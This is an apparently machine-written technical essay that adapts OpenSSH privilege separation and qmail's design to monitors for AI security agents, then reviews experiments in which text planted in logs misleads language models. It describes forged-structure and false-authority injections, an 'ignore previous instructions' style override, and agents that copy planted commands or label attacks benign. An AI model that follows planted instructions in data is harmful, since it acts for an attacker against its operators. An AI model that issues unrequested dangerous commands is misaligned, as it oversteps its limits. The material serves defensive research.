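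In version 10.0, OpenSSH (2025) moved the user authentication code into a third program, sshd-auth. The code reachable before login now has a separate address space from the rest of the connection code and is removed from memory once authentication is over. While a user is logging in, a listener and a monitor run as root, and only the unprivileged sshd-auth process handles the client's data. According to OpenSSH's README, this unprivileged part has a dedicated account named "sshd" and the empty directory /var/empty.

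In 2026, version 10.4 made checks on the connection state passed between the processes stricter, as OpenSSH (2026) describes. Version 10.5, also released that year, began checking whether a client's public key is of an allowed type before parsing it, so attackers can reach less of the parsing code without logging in.

The split also depends on the operating system. Provos and colleagues noted that privilege separation has to end at login if the system can't pass file descriptors between processes. Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing* (2026) reports that, for this reason, the process still keeps root after login on a few old platforms. The maintainers plan to drop those platforms unless someone finds an alternative.

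### Four actions on twelve hosts

A SOC could divide its own system in the same way. The investigation agent would be the unprivileged child. The monitor would be a short conventional program with no model in it, which would replace the response agent and hold the credential for isolating hosts. After reading WEB-7's log, the agent would send the monitor two numbers, the only input the monitor accepts. One number selects from four actions: isolate a host, reconnect it, send the case to an analyst, or close the alert. The other selects from twelve hosts, including WEB-7 and DC-1.

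An attacker who controls the agent can choose among 4 × 12 = 48 requests. That choice conveys log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A written finding of 1,000 characters, with 95 possible characters in each position, can carry about 6,570 bits. That is enough for a shell command, a host name that isn't on the list, or a new instruction to the next model that reads the finding, none of which the two numbers can carry.

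But one of the 48 requests is to isolate DC-1, and the attacker can send it as easily as any other. If the monitor refused only that request, the attacker could no longer cause the worst outage but would still have 47 requests to choose from, or about 5.6 bits. The number of bits measures how many requests the attacker can choose from, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a single request can do.

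OpenSSH's interface is safe partly because the requests it allows can do little harm. A compromised child can ask the monitor whether a password is correct, but any client can learn that by trying to log in. It can also get a signature on a key exchange, as can every client that connects. The child does gain some extra information, such as whether a user name exists, and may be able to choose what the monitor signs, but neither is comparable to shutting down a company's domain controller. A SOC can't make its list of allowed requests equally low-risk without removing the actions it needs in an emergency.

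It can borrow some of OpenSSH's other limits. Without a limit on the number of requests, the attacker could isolate all twelve hosts one after another. A rule that each case may isolate only one host, once, prevents that. If the case system also supplies the host, as in the earlier design with a reference to WEB-7, the agent chooses only among four actions, which is two bits. The monitor could also have stages, and accept a request to isolate DC-1 only after DC-1's own security software has raised an alert. A stage of this kind is useful only if the monitor confirms the alert itself, as OpenSSH's monitor confirms a login. (Later designs apply such checks to every tool call an agent makes.)

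Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker can gain complete control of the child, and a SOC would be wise to assume the same about its agent. Taking over the child requires a programming error, which developers can fix once they know about it, whereas a well-chosen sentence may be enough to influence a model, and no comparable fix exists. But a sentence gives the attacker much less dependable control than running code does, as Pandey and Bhujang's mixed results suggest. Designers of a monitor for a security agent should therefore expect bad requests regularly, including some that the agent sends by mistake with no attacker involved.

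### What the monitor can check

When the child sends a password, OpenSSH's monitor checks it against a password record that the child can neither read nor change, so the monitor doesn't have to rely on the child's judgement.

The SOC needs an investigation agent because it has no comparable record of whether WEB-7 is compromised. The monitor can confirm that a request has the right form, that WEB-7 is a real host and that the case is open. But a request to isolate a healthy WEB-7 passes all of these checks, and so does a request to close the alert while an intruder is still active.

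The monitor can still check some of the facts behind a request without a model reading the planted user name. Suppose that name leads the agent to conclude that someone has guessed a password on WEB-7. The log records the result of every login attempt in a field that the server fills in, so the monitor could look for a successful login and refuse to isolate the server if there is none. If the agent identifies DC-1 as the source of the attack, the monitor could compare DC-1's address with the source address that WEB-7 recorded for the connection.

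These checks can disprove particular claims, but they can't establish that WEB-7 is safe. An intruder may have entered through a flaw in the web application, which would leave no successful login in the log. An intruder who controls WEB-7 may also be able to change what it records. If the monitor refused every isolation request that lacked a matching login, it would block correct requests in these cases.

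The 2015 flaw shows why a monitor's facts should be stored where the unprivileged process can't change them. For example, a monitor might isolate a host only if its case is marked "severe". If the investigation agent can edit that field, it can satisfy the check itself. A human approval step can fail in a similar way. If the screen shows the host name that the agent supplied, but the isolation tool uses a separate identifier, an analyst may approve the isolation of WEB-7 and cut off DC-1. The monitor should fetch both the host name and the identifier from the same protected record, and ignore any later version that the agent sends.

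Even a check against a reliable record can go wrong. Mynavi News' *OpenSSHに認証回避の脆弱性、パスワード無効のアカウントにもログイン可能* (2026) describes a flaw in some Linux systems, including Alpine Linux, that use the musl C library without PAM. When someone entered a password longer than 256 bytes, musl's hashing function returned an error marker. Some accounts without a password had the same marker stored in place of a password hash, so the two values matched and the server could accept the login. OpenSSH's developers located the cause outside OpenSSH but added a workaround in November 2026.

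That mistake had a clear fix, because everyone agrees that an account without a password should reject all passwords. If a SOC's monitor wrongly allows WEB-7 to be isolated, analysts may need hours to determine that the server was healthy, and may still disagree about whether isolating it was reasonable given what they knew.

### When the monitor terminates

OpenSSH's monitor terminates when it receives an invalid request. This is an example of failing closed, which means refusing access when something goes wrong. A correctly working child never sends an invalid request, so receiving one is strong evidence of an error or an attack. Ending the connection also does little harm, because the main process keeps listening, other users stay connected, and the person who loses the connection is probably the attacker. Provos and colleagues describe the ideal result of an error as "denial of service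 to the adversary himself".

In a SOC, the same rule would work in the attacker's favour, because the agent investigating WEB-7 works for the defenders. If the planted user name gets the agent to request an action on host 13 when there are only 12, and the monitor terminates, the investigation ends while the password guessing continues. If one monitor serves the whole SOC, every other investigation stops too. Running a separate monitor for each case would keep the others going, but would still end the investigation of this attacker, which is the one the attacker most wants to stop.

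The software around the model can prevent some of these failures by forcing every output to be one of the 48 pairs. It can't make the agent send a useful request, or prevent one that has the right form but is invalid at that moment, such as a second isolation when the monitor allows only one. An SSH server can safely disconnect a client that stays silent for 120 seconds, because nobody has gained access, but an investigation agent that stays silent for that long gives a possible intruder two more minutes to act.

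OpenSSH administrators sometimes face a milder form of this trade-off. Those who couldn't install the fix for the 2024 race condition could turn off the login time limit. According to Qualys, this prevented the attack but let idle connections fill every slot and keep legitimate users out. Version 9.8 also began temporarily blocking addresses whose clients repeatedly fail to log in or crash the server. It takes the address from the connection, so it avoids the parsing mistakes that let attackers misdirect DenyHosts. But many people can share one address, and OpenSSH warns administrators to consider this when choosing settings.

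For a login server, refusing access is nearly always the safer choice when a request is doubtful. A SOC has no such default for WEB-7. If the monitor leaves the server connected whenever a request is invalid, an intruder can stay on it. If the monitor isolates the server, an attacker can take the company's website offline by provoking an invalid request.

A monitor for security agents could reject the invalid request, keep the alert open and pass the case to an analyst. It could treat a missed deadline the same way, in case the agent stops responding. Starting a new agent on the same log would help less, because it would read the same planted text. The analyst should see the original log entries and the rejected request, since the agent's explanation may repeat what the attacker wrote. This keeps the investigation going, but it uses analysts' time, and the attacker can create more cases with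 a few failed logins each. The monitor could group cases that come from the same host and source address, although an attacker with many addresses could get around that.

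## qmail and the limits of least privilege

A monitor like OpenSSH's restricts what a compromised process can do, but it can't ensure that the process's answers are true. Daniel J. Bernstein ran into a similar limit with qmail, a mail server he began writing in 1995. He divided it into small programs with separate user accounts and few permissions, and at first he presented this division as a reason for its security. By 2007 he thought that restricting the programs' permissions had contributed nothing to its security.

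### Programs that don't trust each other

A mail server accepts messages from strangers, keeps them in a queue, and delivers them to local users or passes them on to other servers. The most popular one in 1995 was Sendmail, and its security holes were the reason Bernstein started qmail. The entire Sendmail system ran as root, as Bernstein explains in *The qmail security guarantee*, so the operating system's own protections could not catch its mistakes. qmail gives each job to a different program:

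| Program | Account | Job |
|---|---|---|
| qmail-smtpd | qmaild | Receives mail from the network |
| qmail-queue | qmailq | Adds a message to the queue |
| qmail-send | qmails | Manages the queue |
| qmail-rspawn, qmail-remote | qmailr | Deliver mail to other servers |
| qmail-start, qmail-lspawn | root | Start the system and the local deliveries |
| qmail-local | The recipient's own | Delivers mail to a local user |

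The programs that run as qmaild, qmails and qmailr form three groups, and Bernstein designed each group to withstand attacks by the others. He wrote that even an intruder who controlled all three accounts and the mail queue could not take over the machine.

In the slides *qmail*, Dominus (2004) works through what an attacker would gain from each of qmail's programs. Someone who tricks qmail-queue into running a command can write files into the queue directory, which any user can already do by sending mail. Someone who tricks qmail-send may be able to read or alter other people's messages. Dominus considers that bad, but the same trick against Sendmail gives the attacker control of the whole machine.

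The separate accounts also protect qmail from becoming a confused deputy. Users of both mail servers can keep a file of delivery instructions, and a malicious user could make that file a link to someone else's secret file. Because Sendmail runs as root, it needs its own code to check whether the user could read the file, and that code has had quite a few bugs. qmail starts qmail-local under the recipient's account, so the operating system refuses the read if the recipient lacks permission. The launcher in the reworked compiler case relied on the same check when it opened the debugging file with only the user's permissions.

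### Bernstein's reassessment

In March 1997, Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. Ten years later, nobody had collected it. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) raised the offer to $1,000 and tried to work out which parts of the design explained qmail's security record.

His answer was that qmail had very few bugs and little code, and he wrote that minimising privilege "didn't help at all". Version 1.03 had 124,540 words of code, against 232,188 in the Sendmail release of a month earlier. He knew of four bugs in the qmail 1.0 releases, or about one for every 31,000 words, and considered none of them a security hole. Sendmail's release notes reported hundreds of bugs.

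Bernstein imagines a bug in qmail-remote that lets an attacker take over the qmailr account. The attacker can't touch root's files but can steal and corrupt all the mail leaving the system. He calls this a security disaster. He also regrets having drawn attention to how little of qmail's code could affect root's files, because almost all of it could affect ordinary users' files or mail, and those users had security requirements too.

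His other example is a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up the addresses of websites. Researchers had confined it so that it couldn't read the local disk, which it didn't need to do. An attacker who exploited a bug in the helper could still steal the user's web connections by changing the addresses it returned, because the helper had to return addresses to do its job.

The investigation agent reading WEB-7's log is in much the same position, because an attacker who wants to corrupt its finding can do so through the agent's normal output alone.

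Bernstein credits qmail's split into separate processes with preventing bugs. The processes can't read each other's variables, and each has a relatively small state, so the programmer has fewer chances to let data flow somewhere unexpected. He dismisses only the idea that the split made the remaining bugs harmless.

### Code that an attacker can take over safely

Bernstein proposes three ways to reduce the number of security holes: make fewer mistakes per line, write less code, and reduce the amount of trusted code. Code is trusted if its failure could violate the user's security requirements, and untrusted if it can't violate them even when an attacker controls it completely. Designers can put untrusted code in what he calls an "untrusted prison", which restricts what it can see and affect.

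Bernstein admits that he put none of qmail's code in such a prison. A program with few permissions may still be trusted code. The Netscape helper, for example, had lost its access to the disk, but users still depended on it for correct addresses.

Bernstein illustrates the alternative with the part of Sendmail that extracts an email address from the header of a message. In 2003, Mark Dowd discovered a hole in this code that let a remote attacker gain root by sending a message. Suppose an interpreter ran the same faulty code but let it interact with the rest of the system only by reading this one message and printing one string. An attacker who took over the code could choose the address it prints. But the attacker wrote the message and could have put any address in it, so the bug gives them no new power.

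The second example is jpegtopnm, a program that reads a compressed JPEG image and writes an uncompressed bitmap. Bernstein describes how to imprison it with existing Unix tools:

- Set the limit on new files and network connections to zero.
- Change the root of its file system to an empty directory.
- Run it under a user ID that no other process uses, and prevent it from starting new processes.
- Limit its memory, then run it with one input and one output.

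Some of these steps resemble what OpenSSH does to its unprivileged child. But that child can still send requests to a privileged monitor, while the converter can only produce a picture. An attacker who takes over the converter with a malicious JPEG can choose the bitmap, but could already do that by supplying a different JPEG. Ariel Berkman followed this advice and rebuilt the picture viewer xloadimage as a series of such filters, which left far less trusted code.

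Both examples depend on Bernstein's stated assumption that the user's security requirements allow whoever supplies the input to control the output. That is reasonable for a picture, but it would be wrong for a message assembled from several people's attachments if one attachment must not affect another. In that case, the prison would need further divisions.

The prison doesn't guarantee that the output is sensible, either. A reader commenting on LWN's *Daniel Bernstein: ten years of qmail security* (2007) suggested checking the output afterwards, for example by confirming that the extracted string has the form of an email address. Such a check catches malformed output, but not a well-formed address that differs from the one in the message.

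### Avoiding parsing and delaying merges

One of Bernstein's design rules for qmail is "Don't parse". Parsing converts unstructured text into structured data, and quoting does the reverse, producing text that a parser should convert back correctly. Bernstein observes that both steps often have bugs, and that many of these become security holes when a malicious user controls the original data. qmail's internal files therefore use a very simple format, with a zero byte between entries and a single character at the start of each to identify its type.

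qmail couldn't avoid parsing everywhere, because email has a complicated format of its own. An early version of one program inserted the user's account name into the "From" line without checking for characters, such as parentheses, that needed quoting. Ordinary names worked, so Bernstein's tests missed the error. He recommends turning every quoting rule into a test.

The log-reading blockers that dcid attacked failed in a similar way, because the SSH server wrote the client's address and the client's own text into one line. If the server had stored the two in separate fields, the tools would not have had to search for the boundary.

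Bernstein's rule on merging is meant to keep data apart in this way. His example is a mail reader that displays the subject lines of many messages. Each sender may control one entry in the list but must not affect the others. If the program combines the subjects early and then processes the whole list, a bug in any later step can let one sender's text alter another's entry. Only the last step has to keep the subjects apart if the program processes each one separately and combines them at the end. Bernstein suggests that browsers could delay merging in the same way to reduce cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text on a web page runs as code.

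A language model that reads a whole log starts with text from the attacker, the administrator and the server merged into one input, and it can relate any part of that input to any other. That ability is much of the reason for using a model, but it also lets one planted user name change how the model interprets the lines around it.

### An overflow reported in 2005

In 2005, Georgi Guninski reported three flaws that affected qmail on 64-bit machines. Bernstein still wrote in 2007, "Nobody has found any security holes in qmail." One of the flaws, CVE-2005-1513, was an integer overflow. When qmail calculated how much memory a very long piece of text needed, the result could exceed the largest number the variable could hold and come out far too small, so qmail would write beyond the memory it had reserved.

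Triggering the overflow took gigabytes of data. Bernstein denied that the report described a security hole, because nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each qmail-smtpd process. In his 2007 paper, he wrote that the closest qmail had come to a hole was an unchecked counter that Guninski had pointed out, and again argued that the standard configuration limited memory. Guninski disagreed about at least one of the three flaws. In an update quoted by FreeBSD VuXML, a database of security issues, he calls it exploitable on a 64-bit version of FreeBSD with a lot of virtual memory.

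Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) showed that the defence was incomplete. The researchers examined many qmail packages. All of them limited the memory of qmail-smtpd, to roughly 7 MB on Debian 10, but none limited qmail-local, which uses the same faulty code and also processes mail from outside. Qualys built an exploit that worked remotely against Debian's default installation, given 8 GB of memory and 4 GB of disk space. It could run commands as any user except root and a few system accounts. Ubuntu's *CVE-2005-1513* (2020) rates the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.8.

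Bernstein told Qualys that he ran every qmail service with a memory limit of about 12 MB and recommended that others do the same. He paid no bounty. According to Qualys (2020), in a follow-up message, he regarded the flaw as a vulnerability in the operating system's startup scripts, not in qmail.

Administrators had little chance of knowing about this condition. Solar Designer (2020), in *Re: Short notes on qmail security guarantee*, searched the qmail 1.03 package and found no statement that safe use required a memory limit. The guarantee's web page did mention memory, but only to reject Guninski's claim about qmail-smtpd. In the same thread, Michal Zalewski (2020) accepted that a program's security may depend on unusual conditions, but argued that its developer must then make the program check for them at runtime.

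This makes Bernstein's 2007 claim hard to defend. His own example of a security hole was a way for a user to take over another account, and the Qualys exploit did that on a default installation. The faulty code was in qmail when he made the claim, and Guninski had already reported it. The claim holds only for installations that limit the memory of every qmail program, and qmail's documentation had not included instructions to do that.

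Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, warned that prize challenges like qmail's security guarantee prove little, because the software's developer writes the rules and decides what counts. He added that an unclaimed prize may only mean that few people looked. He also objected that the guarantee excluded denial-of-service attacks, including those in which a small amount of traffic does great damage.

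Zalewski's standard is also useful for security agents. The earlier design with a reference to WEB-7 works only if the agent has no general isolation tool. The software that starts the agent could check for such a tool each time and not run the agent if it finds one, instead of relying on an administrator to remember this restriction.

### The case for limiting damage

The exploit also weakens the claim that privilege minimisation achieved nothing. qmail-local never runs as root, even when the recipient is root, so the attacker could not use this flaw alone to take over the operating system. Bernstein could reply that the attacker still had access to every ordinary user's mail and files, the disaster he had described in 2007. Both points are correct, but Bernstein counts the holes that remain, while a defender of least privilege also considers how much access each one gives an attacker.

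*Qmail retrospective*, a programmer's review of the 2007 paper, agrees with most of it but objects on this point. The bug still needs fixing, but an attacker who crashes an online shop does less harm than one who steals its customers' names, addresses and card details. Bernstein concedes part of this when he writes that minimising privilege might reduce the damage from some holes, but he complains that people treat the reduction as progress towards a system with no holes.

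Eliminating bugs is at least imaginable for a compiler or a mail server, and Bernstein thought programmers might eventually do it in very large systems. No comparable goal exists for a model that a sentence can mislead, so limiting damage matters more to a SOC than it did to Bernstein.

After the agent has read an attacker's text, the SOC can use Bernstein's definition of untrusted code to decide whether it can rely on each of the agent's outputs. Limits on damage don't help with that decision.

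### Extracting a field and giving a verdict

The test compares two situations. In the first, the program works correctly and the attacker chooses the input. In the second, the attacker also controls the program. If the second situation lets the attacker obtain nothing that the first did not, the program is untrusted code in Bernstein's sense. Applied to a program that reads one record from WEB-7, it gives different results for different outputs:

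| Output | What a correct program lets the attacker obtain | What control of the program adds |
|---|---|---|
| User name tried in a login | Any text | Nothing |
| Web address in a request's Referer field | Any address | Nothing |
| Client address recorded by the server | Any address the attacker can connect from | Other addresses, such as DC-1's |
| Verdict on a password-guessing attempt | "Malicious" | "Benign" |

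The first two outputs pass, because the client writes those fields. A model could extract them, and a planted instruction could at worst make it return a string the attacker could have typed directly. This holds only if the model has no tools and no access to other records, and the software that receives the string treats it as data.

If the SOC treats the entire log line as something the attacker may have written, a model that extracts the client's address from it passes the test, because the attacker already controls the line. The SOC could give that address to an analyst as a search term. Blocking the address or opening a case on the machine that uses it would be safe only if the server had observed the address. Otherwise, an attacker could type DC-1's address into the user-name field and get the domain controller blocked, much as the attacks on DenyHosts did with other addresses. It is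 safer to take the address from a separate field that only the server can write, without using the model.

The verdict fails under either assumption. A correct program would label the password guessing malicious no matter what user name the attacker typed, but a model deceived by the user name may label it benign. A sandbox like the one around jpegtopnm wouldn't help, because the harm comes through the verdict, which is the one output the model must be able to produce.

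The user name is a safer output than the verdict, even though it can carry hundreds of bits and the verdict only one. The person who typed the user name was entitled to choose it, but an attacker should not be able to choose the verdict on their own attack.

With WEB-7, a deceived model lets the attacker keep guessing passwords and still get the verdict "benign", and the SOC must prevent that combination. An attacker can always get the same verdict by sending a harmless request, but then has to give up the attack. This differs from an example in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent searches files for invoices. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. The paper reasons that an attacker can get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could have achieved the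 same with a real one.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) formalizes a similar comparison for data leaks. It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. Suppose a user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so the assistant is relatively secure. It fails the test if an injection makes it include a password-reset code, because no genuine request would have produced one.

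Dongol's definition covers only leaks, not attacks that make an agent act wrongly without revealing anything, so it couldn't certify a verdict about WEB-7. Dongol also points out that a monitor that blocks every call is secure by this definition, so designers have to check separately that the agent still does its job.

### One model call for each record

Suppose WEB-7 records 43 login attempts in an hour, 40 failed ones by the attacker and three successful ones by an administrator. If a model reads all the records together, a sentence in one of the attacker's records can affect how it interprets the administrator's logins. A SOC could instead call the model separately for each record. Each call contains the same instructions and only one record, and the model returns a few fields in a fixed format. Ordinary code then combines the fields.

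Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the map-reduce pattern, after a method for dividing large computations among many machines. They describe combining the results either with conventional code that tolerates tampering with individual inputs or with a second model, provided that software first restricts what the separate calls can pass to that model, for instance to numbers.

If a separate model call reads each record, the sentence planted in the 17th attempt reaches only the call that reads that attempt. It can't affect the administrator's three records, just as one sender's subject line can't affect another's in Bernstein's mail reader. But the attacker can plant a sentence in all 40 of their own records. If the code counted failed logins from the models' output, the count could fall from 40 to zero.

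The code should therefore take the time, the client's address and the result from fields that the server fills in, and count those. It finds 40 failures from one address whatever the user names contain. The model then handles only text with no fixed format. For example, it could extract the name of the file that a visitor requested from an application's error message. The visitor chose that name, so the extraction passes Bernstein's test, and the code can list which addresses asked for which files.

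Separate calls can still contaminate each other through the combined result. If five calls return DC-1's address as the source of a failed login, the code will count five failures for DC-1, although each call saw only one record. The code also has to compare extracted strings without passing them as text to a second model, because even a file name can be long enough to hold an instruction, which that model would read.

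*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) deals with this by limiting the types of data that the exposed model may hand over. The model can return an integer, for example, or several values if each has a permitted type. An integer can be wrong, but it can't contain a sentence. For WEB-7, the exposed model might return the number of a host in the company's inventory, and the receiving software would reject anything else. A wrong number could still point to DC-1, so the restriction stops instructions from spreading but doesn't ensure that the data is correct.

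This costs money and time, since a busy server produces far more than 43 records an hour. Bernstein expected programmers to protest that they couldn't start a new process for every address they extract. He would have accepted software ten times slower in exchange for security. A SOC trying to stop an intrusion may tolerate less delay, but it can save time and money by parsing regular fields with ordinary code and calling the model only for free text.

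The investigation also becomes less effective. Suppose that after the 40 failures someone logs in to WEB-7 with a backup account, creates a scheduled task and connects to DC-1. Each of these records could be routine, but an analyst would suspect a break-in from their order, which a model given one record at a time cannot use. Ordinary code can find sequences that a programmer anticipated, but a SOC buys an investigation agent largely to find the others.

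Some connections also exist only in the wording. A strange phrase in a user name may turn up an hour later in a file on another server. A fixed set of extracted fields would probably miss it, because nobody knew in advance that the phrase would matter. An investigator also chooses each search after reading the results of the last one, as does Google's triage agent. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that designs that fix the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text are less suited to long tasks such as software engineering, because the agent has to keep inspecting feedback and revising its strategy.

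A SOC can recover part of what it loses by giving a second model the combined table of times, addresses, results and counts. This model can detect that a successful login followed 40 failures, and no planted sentence reaches it if every column holds only restricted values. But it doesn't receive the command the intruder ran or the text of the resulting error, which may distinguish a break-in from a forgotten maintenance script.

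The second model also bases its verdict on safer evidence. An outside attacker can change the columns the server filled in only by behaving differently, for instance by making one attempt from each of 40 addresses. That makes the attack harder to recognise, but the attacker needs 40 addresses to do it, whereas planting a sentence takes only a long enough user-name field.

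## Experiments with instructions planted in logs

Planting a sentence in WEB-7's log takes an attacker almost no effort, so the danger depends on how often a model acts on it. Two experiments from 2026 measured this. Pandey and Bhujang measured corrupted findings by giving a model malicious log entries with planted text and counting how many it reported as harmless. In *LogJack*, Harsh Shah measured misdirected actions by giving models command tools and counting how often they issued a command suggested in the log.

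### Malicious entries reported as harmless

Pandey and Bhujang used gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, as an analyst without tools. They generated log entries from templates, following the field structure of two public intrusion datasets. Each test condition had 200 entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as password guessing or SQL injection (database commands hidden in a web request). They added planted text to one attacker-controlled field of each malicious entry. The model then labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response.

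They tried four kinds of text:

- direct orders to disregard earlier instructions
- false claims of authority, which pose as remarks from SOC staff
- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log followed by a finished verdict
- instructions that look like encoded data

Direct orders and fake encoding never led the model to label a malicious entry benign. The experiment had no malicious entries without planted text, so these results also serve as a rough baseline. They suggest that the model rarely mislabelled malicious entries unless planted text misled it.

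The other two kinds often worked. The table gives their success rate under each defence, as a percentage of malicious entries. Under "Marked fields", tags surround each field and the prompt labels the contents as untrusted data. Each of the last two columns adds one measure to the marked fields, either a filter that removes suspicious phrases or a short list of permitted outputs.

| Task and planted text | Plain prompt | Marked fields | With filter | With constrained output |
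|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label, forged structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary, false authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary, forged structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Advice, false authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Advice, forged structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to nine percentage points, so the rise from 15 to 22 percent with the filter could be due to chance. The rise to 33 percent with constrained output is probably real.

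Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt. Under the plain prompt, forged structure succeeded 96 percent of the time. The corrupted summaries left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. Almost none contained an explicit "benign" label, so a program that searched for that label would have missed nearly all of them. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports a 16.1 percent success rate for a similar attack on a log summariser, averaged over 2,250 runs with five open models and nine test conditions.

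The harm from a mislabelled entry depends on how many entries the attack leaves. If the 15 percent rate applied to the 40 failed logins on WEB-7, the model would label about six benign and the SOC would still see the other 34 labelled malicious. An SQL injection may need only one request, so a single wrong label could hide the whole attack.

### Choosing among permitted answers

With constrained output, the software accepts only a label such as "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", or one of a few prewritten sentences. The labels have to include "benign" because many alerts are false alarms, but "benign" is also the answer the attacker wants.

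The restriction also comes too late to affect how the model reads the entry. Pandey and Bhujang argue that a false claim of authority changes how much weight the model gives to the evidence, and that the model then picks a permitted answer accordingly. Forged structure leads it to choose a reassuring summary from the list. The verdict had already failed Bernstein's test for untrusted code, and these results show how often an attacker might exploit that.

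False authority was more effective with constrained output than with marked fields alone, which is harder to explain. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that forcing a choice between two labels leads to more "benign" decisions. They did not test this, and their description of the method lists three labels. The same restriction barely changed the result for forged structure, which went from 17 to 16 percent.

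A designer can instead make it harder for the model to recommend inaction, which is the dangerous answer. Pandey and Bhujang propose that the model must first cite explicit evidence that software can check. If the model called the logins on WEB-7 a scheduled test, the software would look for that test in the SOC's calendar, which an attacker can't edit by typing a user name.

Response agents have the same weakness when they choose from a list of actions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose model selects an action, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and supplies the target. Conventional software then checks the target's format and inserts it into a prepared command. Attackers can't inject their own commands, but Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that they can still manipulate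 the choice of action and target.

### Commands copied from cloud logs

Shah wrote 32 texts and planted them in realistic cloud records, including application logs, error reports and software build output. Another ten records contained ordinary errors and no attack. The agents could read these records and had two tools that accepted any command. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran.

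Eight models each received every planted text five times, for a total of 160 trials per model with each version of the agent's instructions. The standard version allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. A stricter version required it to report its findings without fixing anything. The table shows the percentage of trials in which a model issued the planted command word for word, or any command the test software classified as dangerous.

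| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless records | Planted command, told not to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 44 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 18 | 0.6 |
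| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack in 115 of its 160 trials and never copied a planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 31 trials. It issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 copied planted commands word for word, which is evidence that the attacker influenced it. Its 15.6 percent rate of dangerous commands is not, because the rate was slightly higher with harmless records.

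Llama's 44 percent on harmless records is a problem even without an attacker. Some of those records described already resolved incidents and listed the steps taken. An agent that treats such a list as instructions may repeat an old repair on a system that no longer needs it.

Counting exact copies also misses some successful attacks. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified planted text as suspicious and removed the web address where the command would have sent data. It still issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a production system.

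Shah's test software identified dangerous commands by matching them against text patterns that nobody had validated, a method Shah calls brittle. The 19.4 percent figure for Sonnet depends entirely on this method and may include commands that a human reviewer would consider harmless investigation. The word-for-word counts are more reliable because a command also had to match the planted one.

Neither Shah nor Pandey and Bhujang tested a production agent. Shah notes that many real agents have narrower tools, and that for those agents the results are an upper limit on the harm.

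### Telling an agent not to act

The instruction not to carry out fixes worked for most models. With it, four of the eight never issued a planted command, and three others did so in less than 2 percent of trials. Llama still did so in 30 percent of trials.

However, Llama obeyed the same instruction in all 50 trials with the harmless records. A company that tested its agent only on such records would have concluded that the instruction always worked.

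The zeros for the other models are also uncertain, because a model that issues no planted command in 160 trials could still have a true rate as high as 2.3 percent. An attacker can also try repeatedly. At Opus's rate of one success in 160 trials, 100 independent attempts would have about a 47 percent chance of at least one success.

Removing the command tools gives a stronger guarantee, as does withholding the isolation credential from the investigation agent on WEB-7. Shah recommends limiting tools in this way but did not test it as a separate condition. An agent without those tools would run none of the planted commands, provided it had no other way to run a command.

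Shah did not score the agents' reports, which could still mislead whoever carries out the repairs in the agents' place. An agent that obeyed the instruction not to act may still have recommended the planted command in its report. The low figures in the last column of the table count only misdirected actions, so they are not evidence that the findings were sound.

### A false cause with a harmful remedy

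Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, attacked agents that diagnose faults in IT systems and measured what the agents recommended. They used three test applications and had no inside access. Their tool sent malformed requests to an application's public pages so that the application would log errors containing the planted text. The same requests could cause enough errors to raise an alert, which started the agent.

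The planted text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and suggested a fix that would weaken the system, for example by replacing a program with an older version that had known security holes. Agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adopted the attacker's fix in 90 percent of 180 trials. Another model judged whether the agent's fix matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

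They also tried ten common prompt injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, against the combination of application and agent that had been easiest to mislead. None worked, and in just over half of these trials the agent recognised the text as malicious. A SOC that tests its agent only with well-known injections could therefore become far too confident in it. The result agrees with Pandey and Bhujang's for direct orders. Their simulated analyst, based on earlier research, had predicted that direct orders would succeed 92 percent of the time under the plain prompt when labelling entries, but the real rate was zero.

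The agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing by adding true details. In one trial, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker's text had not mentioned, and included it in its diagnosis. Human approval is weaker protection when the request contains accurate internal information that the reviewer would not expect an outsider to know.

Pasquini and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent's proposed remedy matched the attacker's. Such a remedy is a corrupted finding, and it leads to a misdirected action if a person or a second agent carries it out.

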